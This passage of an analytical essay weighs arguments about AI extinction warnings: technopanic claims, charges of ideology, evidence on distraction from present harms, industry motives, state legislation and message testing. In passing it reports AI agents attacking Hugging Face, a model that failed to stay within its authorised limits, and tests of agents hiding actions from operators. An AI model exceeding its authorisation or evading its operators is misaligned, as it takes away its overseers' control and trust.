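The failure of past doomsday predictions is a good reason to doubt a new one that offers only a date. But no one would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would show only failures however high the risk was. Predictions of smaller disasters, such as pandemics, have sometimes come true. Researchers can also test whether an AI agent hides its actions or evades its operators, whereas the Mayan calendar offered no mechanism to examine. Some of the new warnings carry dates close enough to check. R Street Institute quotes Jacob Coxon's view that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.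 If people are still plainly in charge in 2028, that should count against his view.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) develops this suspicion further. It defines a *technopanic* as an intense reaction to a new technology by the public, politicians and academics. It describes news outlets competing to print the most alarming headline about AI in 2023, and argues that the resulting fear pushes policymakers towards rules that would stifle useful inventions. The signs of a technopanic it lists include quasi-religious language, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping state control and silence about the downsides of that control. The paper accepts that AI can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them calmly.

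The signs fit some of Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". An official who first reads about the subject there may well stop reading. But their list of extreme rhetoric also includes the physicist Max Tegmark, who was correcting the Terminator story told in headlines. He wrote that a superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity not because it had turned evil or conscious, "but because it turned competent". If the label covers both Tegmark and those headlines, it depends more on whether Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reject the conclusion than on how it is argued.

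The technopanic argument is a useful reminder that frightened legislators can pass bad laws. But officials cannot use it to identify which alarms are false, because people can describe a real danger hysterically and a reassuring tone is not evidence of safety.

### The charge of ideology

In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, told Fox News that the predictions of human extinction were "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". Townhall (2026), a conservative site that agrees with him, reported the remarks. Sankar blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. He said its members had predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing", and had taken over the minds of AI researchers.

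Sankar's view has some merit, since Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that social pressure within the field raises estimates of the danger. But his history is wrong, because I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, decades before the movement existed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also spent long careers building AI before they began to warn about it, so they don't seem like recruits to a cult.

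A complete explanation of why people believe something doesn't establish whether it is true. Sankar's view could be explained in the same way, since his company earns money when governments buy AI. He contrasts the prophecies with "technical reality", and that part of his claim can be checked. The OpenAI records from July are technical evidence, and they show agents doing things their developers had not intended, though nothing close to ending humanity.

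Sankar spoke as a company executive, so his remarks show that the idea circulates near government, but not that it guides policy. Trump's posts, in which he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, are slightly better evidence that it does. A president who sees critics as conspirators has little reason to study their arguments, but a few posts don't reliably show what he thinks.

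### The fear of emergency powers

Some people worry less about AI than about what frightened governments would do to stop it. An essay in New Humanist warns that fear can "harden law into tyranny", as democracies invoke emergency powers and suspend freedoms. It holds that new laws on superintelligence should be open to public debate and legal challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It faults even mild measures by this standard. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes without an act of Parliament or Congress, and the EU's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no clause that makes it expire unless legislators renew it.

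So far governments have not seized emergency powers over AI, and the institutes can only make recommendations. The fear expressed in the essay is better founded for some of the proposals. Yudkowsky wants governments to track every advanced chip sold. According to R Street, violating the Sanders bill could bring a 20-year prison sentence. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors who could enter private laboratories in many countries, and a government could misuse that power.

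A person who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can share this concern, because the concern is about the remedy. Governments tend to take emergency powers after a shock, when legislators have little time to argue, so anyone who fears such powers may want ordinary laws in place beforehand. Most of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues propose would pass the essay's test. A ban is harder to make reversible, since a law that must be renewed every few years gives no protection if a majority fails to renew it.

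Little evidence supports this as an explanation of what officials do. The closest official statement is Howard Lutnick's complaint about censorship in the name of national security. Officials who dismiss the warnings usually talk about growth and China instead.

### Elections and rare events

Observers often blame the election cycle. A minister who restricts AI immediately annoys companies and investors but gets no thanks for preventing a disaster, like Taleb's hypothetical legislator who mandates locked cockpit doors just before 9/11. Politicians may also neglect dangers outside living memory, as Frankel complained during the pandemic.

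Polls show public support for regulating AI, so fear of angry voters, though plausible, is a poor explanation for inaction. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In 2025 the University of Maryland found that majorities in both parties favoured five proposals for regulating AI, even though many respondents accepted that regulation might harm innovation. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that the British public wanted far stricter rules than the government did.

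Voters may want AI regulation but not choose a party because of it. Someone can tell a pollster that AI rules are urgent and then vote on the price of food. The polls do not settle this, because they measure what people favour, not what would change their vote. They also do not show whether voters are thinking about extinction. New Humanist cites YouGov figures showing that the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, though a large majority still did not name it.

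Policymakers' short time horizons also do not explain the rejection by themselves. A president who believed Amodei's September warning would expect the disaster during his own term and would have strong electoral reasons to prevent it. Short horizons can explain inaction only among officials who already think the danger is distant or unreal.

### A worked case: Brookings in July 2025

In a July 2025 commentary that centred on how far away the danger was, Brookings welcomed the Paris summit's turn to more urgent harms. It noted that policymakers were inclined to dismiss existential risk as speculative, but it accepted that nobody had solved the alignment problem and that building a generally intelligent or superintelligent system before someone did would be "extremely risky".

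Brookings offered reassurance about the timing of an intelligence explosion, which requires AI that can do AI research. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing such research, even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time. It added that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had been only a modest improvement and made up answers about 37% of the time. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

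Fourteen months later, the two leading companies reported something quite different. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set its priorities, and Help Net Security reported that the system had needed human intervention in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks it completed. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

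Both companies assessed their own work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Both also benefit from looking advanced. But even if Anthropic's figure were halved, agents would still be leading about an eighth of the work at a major laboratory. That is far more than "not a shred of evidence", and it removes the main support for the claim that there is plenty of time.

Other parts of the Brookings argument have held up better. Exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite world, and an AI that helps with research will not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, because experiments take time and scarce chips, and later discoveries may be harder to make. The survey of researchers has not been refuted either, because it asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, and developers may get there by adding new methods. The claim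 that some present harms are more urgent does not depend on what agents can do in a laboratory, though it weakens as the more distant danger gets closer.

The Brookings commentary also described AI models as tools that "will do what human developers and deployers tell them to do", but qualified this with examples of systems that followed an instruction in ways nobody wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much more like those examples than like tools that do what they are told.

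The warning about alignment is as strong as before, because the condition Brookings set for safe development remains unmet, as Hubinger's admission about Anthropic confirms. The delay Brookings counted on has also shrunk. Officials who set the danger aside in 2025 for the reasons Brookings gave should, by the same reasoning, now give it more time. But the commentary did not specify what evidence would end the wait, so a busy official can easily keep repeating last year's conclusion.

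## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms or serve AI companies?

Brookings considered present harms more urgent than extinction. Other critics say that talk of extinction makes those harms harder to deal with. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this demand and examines it critically. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, but said these fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

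Some critics add that AI companies spread the warnings because they profit from them. This charge needs separate evidence from the charge that the warnings distract from present harms, because a sincere warning can still distract legislators, and a company can profit from a warning that distracts nobody.

Extinction warnings could distract at least three groups from present harms. Members of the public who read about extinction might worry less about faked videos or biased hiring software. Funders might move money from research on existing systems to research on future ones. Legislators might spend their limited time on the most advanced models and never address the software that insurers and employers already use. In each case, critics are claiming that present harms would have received more attention without the warnings, which is harder to show than that the warnings received a lot of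 attention.

### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence is about the public and comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

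In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that these ratings might reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it was, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

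| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
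| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their p-values to account for testing many at once.

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and six of the seven measures of that concern rose slightly. The seventh, from the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points, just short of statistical significance. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped there, critics could have cited that fall as a sign of distraction. The third experiment asked more people the same question and found a small rise, which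 makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But it included no Britons, so British readers might react differently.

Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments measured how five headlines affected members of the public. They did not measure the effect of several years of news coverage, or any effect on legislators or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulatory attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, claims too much when it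 cites the experiments to show that the distraction charge "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, give a reason to expect extinction warnings to distract from present harms. They call Skynet charismatic, borrowing the sociologist Max Weber's term for the quality that leads people to treat a leader as having exceptional powers. They compare it with the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public concern than the sandy blind mole-rat, another endangered animal. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about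 missing AI narratives* similarly remarked that Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories about superintelligence, which makes it easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Agar and Vilaça draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, someone who worries more about Skynet will worry less about something else, and they fear that people are worrying less about climate change as a result. They also think that the *Terminator* films crowd out serious discussion of the workers AI displaces and the electricity it uses.

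Agar and Vilaça usefully distinguish *intrinsic* causes of worry, which are new evidence about a threat, such as news of the attack on Hugging Face, from *extrinsic* ones, such as a well-made film like *Terminator 2*. But they do not estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves, or how much of the present worry comes from films. Their suggestion that people worry about it too much is therefore a conjecture.

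Researchers used the COVID-19 pandemic to test the finite pool of worry hypothesis. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Elke Weber, studied the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. They found that as people worried more about COVID-19 and paid it more attention, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

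People can apparently take on a new worry without giving up an old one, which fits what Hoes and Gilardi found. Attention seems to be more limited, and because legislatures and newsrooms depend on it, the distraction charge is more plausible for them than for the public. The pandemic is an imperfect comparison, though, because COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, while extinction and biased software both fall under AI. A legislator who becomes interested in AI because of an extinction warning may later write a bill about deepfakes.

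### Research money

Figures on research funding are incomplete, but the available ones do not show a collapse in funding for work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, the summer of the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms. Foundations can be slow to change priorities, so these grants are evidence only against a rapid shift.

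Not all specialists have shifted their focus to catastrophic risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. "Dangerous capabilities" tied for fourth place with the loss of a shared sense of reality.

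Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two prominent critics of extinction talk, also complained in Scientific American that too many publications on AI come from corporate laboratories or from academics with disproportionate industry funding. If they are right, companies influence research far more through funding than through their predictions, and would still do so if nobody mentioned extinction.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the case that best fits the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In 2025 it kept extreme risks in its remit and stopped working on bias. But ministers justified the change by citing crime and national security. The extinction warnings may have made it easier for them to treat bias as minor, though nothing they said shows this.

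### What legislators worked on

Better data exist for American state legislatures, because researchers count their bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills from 42 states that could affect companies that develop or use AI. Frontier and other general-purpose models accounted for 2.9% of the bills, and a separate "AI safety" category for 5.4%. High-risk automated decisions accounted for 11.7%, generative AI for 10.9%, employment for 9.6% and health for 8.8%. The count excludes election bills and changes to criminal law, so it probably understates legislators' work on present harms. A University of Florida analysis, summarised in AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later*, found that the largest group of bills concerned the public sector.

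The picture was similar in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen covered companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reported that six further states had introduced bills on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Brennen found that only one of them, Illinois, was about to join California and New York in passing such a law.

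One development seems to fit the critics' prediction. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado greatly weakened its 2024 law. But Gluck and colleagues report that opposition to such laws came particularly from industry and free-market advocates, who said the laws would stifle innovation. Brennen also suspects that federal pressure affected which laws states passed. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but exempted some subjects, including child safety. These accounts suggest that business and the White House did more damage to the anti-discrimination laws than fear of superintelligence did.

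A count of bills is an imperfect measure of legislators' time, since SB 1047, the Californian bill on severe risks that Governor Newsom vetoed, may have taken more hours than dozens of minor bills. Even so, Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems around the time of that veto. American figures also don't address an objection in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that the existential framing reflects the fears of wealthy countries. In Kenya, whose people have no vote in California, misinformation campaigns were already doing damage before large language models arrived.

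### Did the warnings redirect policy?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives play up future dangers so that present ones look small. He describes this as the reverse of what American tobacco executives did in December 1953, when they met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He claims that Elon Musk tried something similar to the AI executives' strategy in 2013 by promoting the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to stop a plan for high-speed trains in California.

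Kayser-Bril relies mainly on timing. He cites a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021, neither of which lists the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

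Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the same speech in a paper on the assumptions behind predictions of AI catastrophe. They add that Yoshua Bengio, who had warned of extinction, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047. They also borrow the phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be pleasant to have compared with the real ones.

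These examples show that policymakers listened to people who fear extinction, but not that they stopped listening to anyone else. Von der Leyen also praised the AI Act in her 2023 speech, and companies had reasons to lobby against the Act whether or not anybody feared extinction. SB 1047 would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on AI companies, so it is a poor example of extinction warnings protecting them. Bareis and colleagues also write that close ties between JD Vance and technology investors helped move the extinction agenda into the centre of American policymaking. This claim is hard to reconcile with Vance's mockery of "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, or with Trump's posts about a hoax.

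Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic articles, few of which discuss who owns AI or what infrastructure it needs. It is fair to criticize the articles for this omission, but the review cannot show whether research on present harms has declined, because Bareis and colleagues found the articles by searching for terms such as "existential risk".

As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the distraction argument is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this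 more simply. Technology executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in policy on their industries while playing risks down.

Swoboda and colleagues also argue that companies respond to present harms when their reputations are at stake. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues concede that extinction warnings could distract somewhat from present harms, because the remedies differ. Removing prejudice from a model's training data may reduce discrimination but do little to keep a future model under control, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between them.

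One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper shows that critics have not proved a causal link, but it argues less convincingly that no link exists, since it also relies on a handful of examples.

### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

AI companies might gain from warning of extinction because the warnings imply that their products are powerful, which attracts customers and investors. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* argues that the industry regularly issues such warnings "because when they do, it excites investors". Anthropic was planning to go public in the autumn of 2026 at a projected valuation of $2 trillion, and the magazine called it a "curious time" for staff to be talking up the technology's destructive power.

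The magazine notes that AI companies often raise enormous sums after issuing ominous warnings. But the companies have often done both since 2023, so fundraising would frequently follow a warning by chance. A proper test would compare investment after warnings with investment at other times.

Warnings can also cost a company money. The New Republic describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns after dangerous AI breaches, as well as the Sanders bill to ban superintelligence. Investors who believed Jacob Coxon would have to consider that Congress might outlaw what Anthropic hoped to build, while those who didn't might conclude only that the company's models were impressive. His warning could therefore raise or lower the share price.

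Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic when he did, which few people would do as a publicity stunt. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) expects him to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week or so. Even if Karpf is right, a new salary might not make up for the shares. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company.

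The companies have also taken steps that cost more than issuing warnings. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Delaying a product is a poor way to advertise it, and these decisions are good evidence that OpenAI thought its models could cause serious trouble. They are weaker evidence that it expected extinction, because a company that feared only lawsuits and another incident like Hugging Face would have had reason to do the same.

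*Regulatory capture* happens when a company gets the government to write rules that suit it and hurt its competitors. In a post on X in October 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting this. He said that if their fear-mongering succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. His worry has a sound economic basis, since a safety department or a licence costs a large company a much smaller share of its income than it costs a start-up. However, LeCun was not neutral, because Meta was giving away its own models at the time and strict rules on releasing models would have hurt it.

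Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, applies the charge to actual laws in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. It says that the rules in California and New York may suit the largest developers but affect smaller firms that build products on the largest models. According to Brennen, these laws require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks, assess the gravest risks and report serious incidents. Those duties fall on the incumbents, so a start-up would feel them only indirectly, for example through higher prices, unless it grew large enough to train a frontier model. This is a much weaker form of capture than LeCun feared. A licence that every developer needed before training a model would come closer to what he feared.

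Companies can also serve their own interests by asking for rules that are too weak. The White House accord lets each signatory choose its own auditor, a rule that large companies can easily accept. The New Republic cites a report in *Politico* that political committees aligned with the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $127 million on more than 100 primary elections in 2026, and that their candidates won about 90% of them. It acknowledges that the purpose of such spending can be unclear, because some of the groups want regulation. Still, the spending shows that the industry has more direct ways to influence Congress than frightening it.

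### Sincere people can be wrong

Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doesn't think the warnings are only marketing. He thinks insiders such as Coxon believe what they say, though he accepts that publicity is a by-product. But he sees no reason for others to share that belief. He says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, a community that formed online around improving its members' reasoning. He calls them "ideologues" and thinks they have talked one another into extreme conclusions. He also expects executives to break any promise that becomes inconvenient.

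This criticism is stronger than the charge of marketing because it also covers people who gave up money to speak. When ten researchers reach the same answer independently, each adds evidence, but if nine of them accepted the tenth's argument, their agreement adds little. The colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon worked for the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from strangers would be. But Karpf exaggerates how closed the group is, as the careers of Hinton and Bengio show.

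Karpf also claims that these believers want the industry to regulate itself, or at most want governments to enforce accords that its leaders have written. That description fits the White House accord better than the July staff letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort. Karpf distrusts Trump's administration too much to want it in charge of AI. He would rather slow the industry by opposing new data centres, and he finds the warnings useful as an argument for doing so, although he doesn't believe a superintelligence will kill everyone.

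### What a speaker's motive can tell you

An AI executive's financial motive for warning about extinction affects how far people should trust the executive's word, but it is not evidence about what AI will do. Similarly, if a roofer says that your roof is about to collapse and will earn money if you believe it, you have a good reason to get a second opinion, but the roofer's motive has no effect on the roof.

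A warning is stronger evidence of danger when the person giving it has nothing to gain. For example, you might start out thinking there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. If a disinterested expert would issue a warning 80% of the time when a model is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe, the warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise your estimate to about 17%. An executive who thinks warnings help sales might issue one 90% of the time when a model is dangerous and 80% of the time when it is safe. That warning should raise your estimate only to about 5.6%. The executive's motive makes the warning very weak evidence, but it gives you no reason to lower your estimate below 5%.

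Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask whether an author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. A similar question applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. A company that sells AI to the government or makes the chips it runs on has an interest in keeping attention away.

Motives matter most when nobody else can check the claim. Nobody can check a prediction of extinction the way they can check a proof, so Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger is only as reliable as his judgement. Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but this hardly mattered because the Lean community could check the proof.

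## Do apocalyptic messages win support for regulation?

Campaigners who believe that AI could kill everyone still have to judge whether saying so will help. A warning can make people worry without making them want a law. People who want a law may never write to a legislator, and a legislator who gets thousands of letters may still fail to pass anything. Success at one stage is therefore weak evidence of success at the next, and the experiments so far have mostly tested whether warnings cause worry.

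### Message tests

The least encouraging test of extinction warnings comes from people who fear extinction themselves. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Pollsters use this method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly.

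Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their results were the most consistent. Existential risk came last. It ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, and its highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the survey, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They say they inferred this from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

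They are also campaigners. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They write as members of the AI safety community who were moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger, so the result was awkward for their side, which makes it more believable. But a poll Seismic ran in June had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, so the test supported a strategy Seismic was already developing.

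The method ranks messages against one another, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages were persuasive, and there was no control group that saw no messages. The test therefore gives a campaigner with room for one message a good reason to choose jobs over extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction messages put people off. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which was about zero without it. Even the winning theme may not lead to action, because people in focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

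Reading a frightening text can change people's views of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 Americans in the first half of 2026, before and after they read a packet of articles. Four of the five packets were neutral explainers, with or without phrases that make AI sound human, and those phrases made little or no difference. The fifth packet, read by 97 people, contained excerpts on catastrophic risks and other large harms, including a claim that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". These readers' views changed substantially. The questions covered loss of control, responsibility for harm, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, but not support for a law. People answered straight after reading, so the change might not last.

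A live talk had a smaller effect on an audience that was already worried. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 members of the audience completed surveys before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, six lowering them and 54 not changing them. Nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight did not change theirs. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

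Soares co-wrote the analysis, there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The difference between newcomers and experts is based on very few people, but it could mean that the message is most persuasive to people who have not yet heard the counterarguments.

### From worry to support for a rule

People who see more risk in AI are more likely to support both slowing its development and outright bans, according to a representative 2023 survey of Americans reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). This correlation does not show that raising someone's fear would change their view of a ban. Support for regulation was also higher among people who trust the government, so campaigners who try to frighten people by describing governments as helpless may weaken that support.

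Factors other than worry also influence support for AI regulation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 poll of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on respondents' political alignment and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. People equally afraid of AI could therefore want different things from their government.

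Bullock and colleagues cite work by Heinrich and Witko, who found that a message about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. This is the closest thing to a direct experiment on support for regulation, but it concerns jobs rather than extinction. An equivalent test for extinction would randomly assign people to see a warning and then ask them about a specific bill. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned extinction headlines, but their published results are about how people rated AI's harms rather than their support for regulation.

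Research on climate change suggests that apocalyptic messages may not win support for regulation. In an experiment reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read letters that an AI had written as if from people living in 2050. The letters increased their empathy for those people but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations. The comparison with AI is loose, since most Americans have heard about climate change for decades and may have settled views on it.

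### Films and the officials who watch them

In the survey experiment *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets on their own. But researchers cannot randomly assign years of film-watching, and science-fiction fans may differ from other people in many ways that affect their views on weapons.

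A film can also influence policy by reaching the president. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer that controls nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war. According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

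Kaplan's account is good evidence that *WarGames* caused Reagan's question, but weaker evidence that it caused the directive, because government specialists had been warning about insecure computers since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had advised the film's writers, so the film partly conveyed an expert warning that officials had neglected.

In the second half of *WarGames*, the main danger is the computer, which keeps trying to launch the missiles to win what it treats as a game. Reagan's directive dealt instead with intruders, the part of the story that matched a problem he and his officials already knew how to describe. The directive also gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting civilian computers. Congress cut that role back in 1987, so a policy prompted by alarm had to be corrected later.

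Joe Biden's case is weaker, because a film at most strengthened a concern about AI that already had several causes. In October 2023 the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, a film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that month. But his staff had been working on AI before the film came out in July, and leading companies gave him their first voluntary safety commitments that same month. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how well AI can clone a voice.

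Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public, although the success of such an apocalyptic film seems to contradict their argument. They explain that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this view, apocalyptic messages can succeed if the audience has something real to compare them with. For AI, the nearest thing so far is a break-in at a software company, which most people will find less vivid than the bombing of a city.

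### ControlAI's campaign

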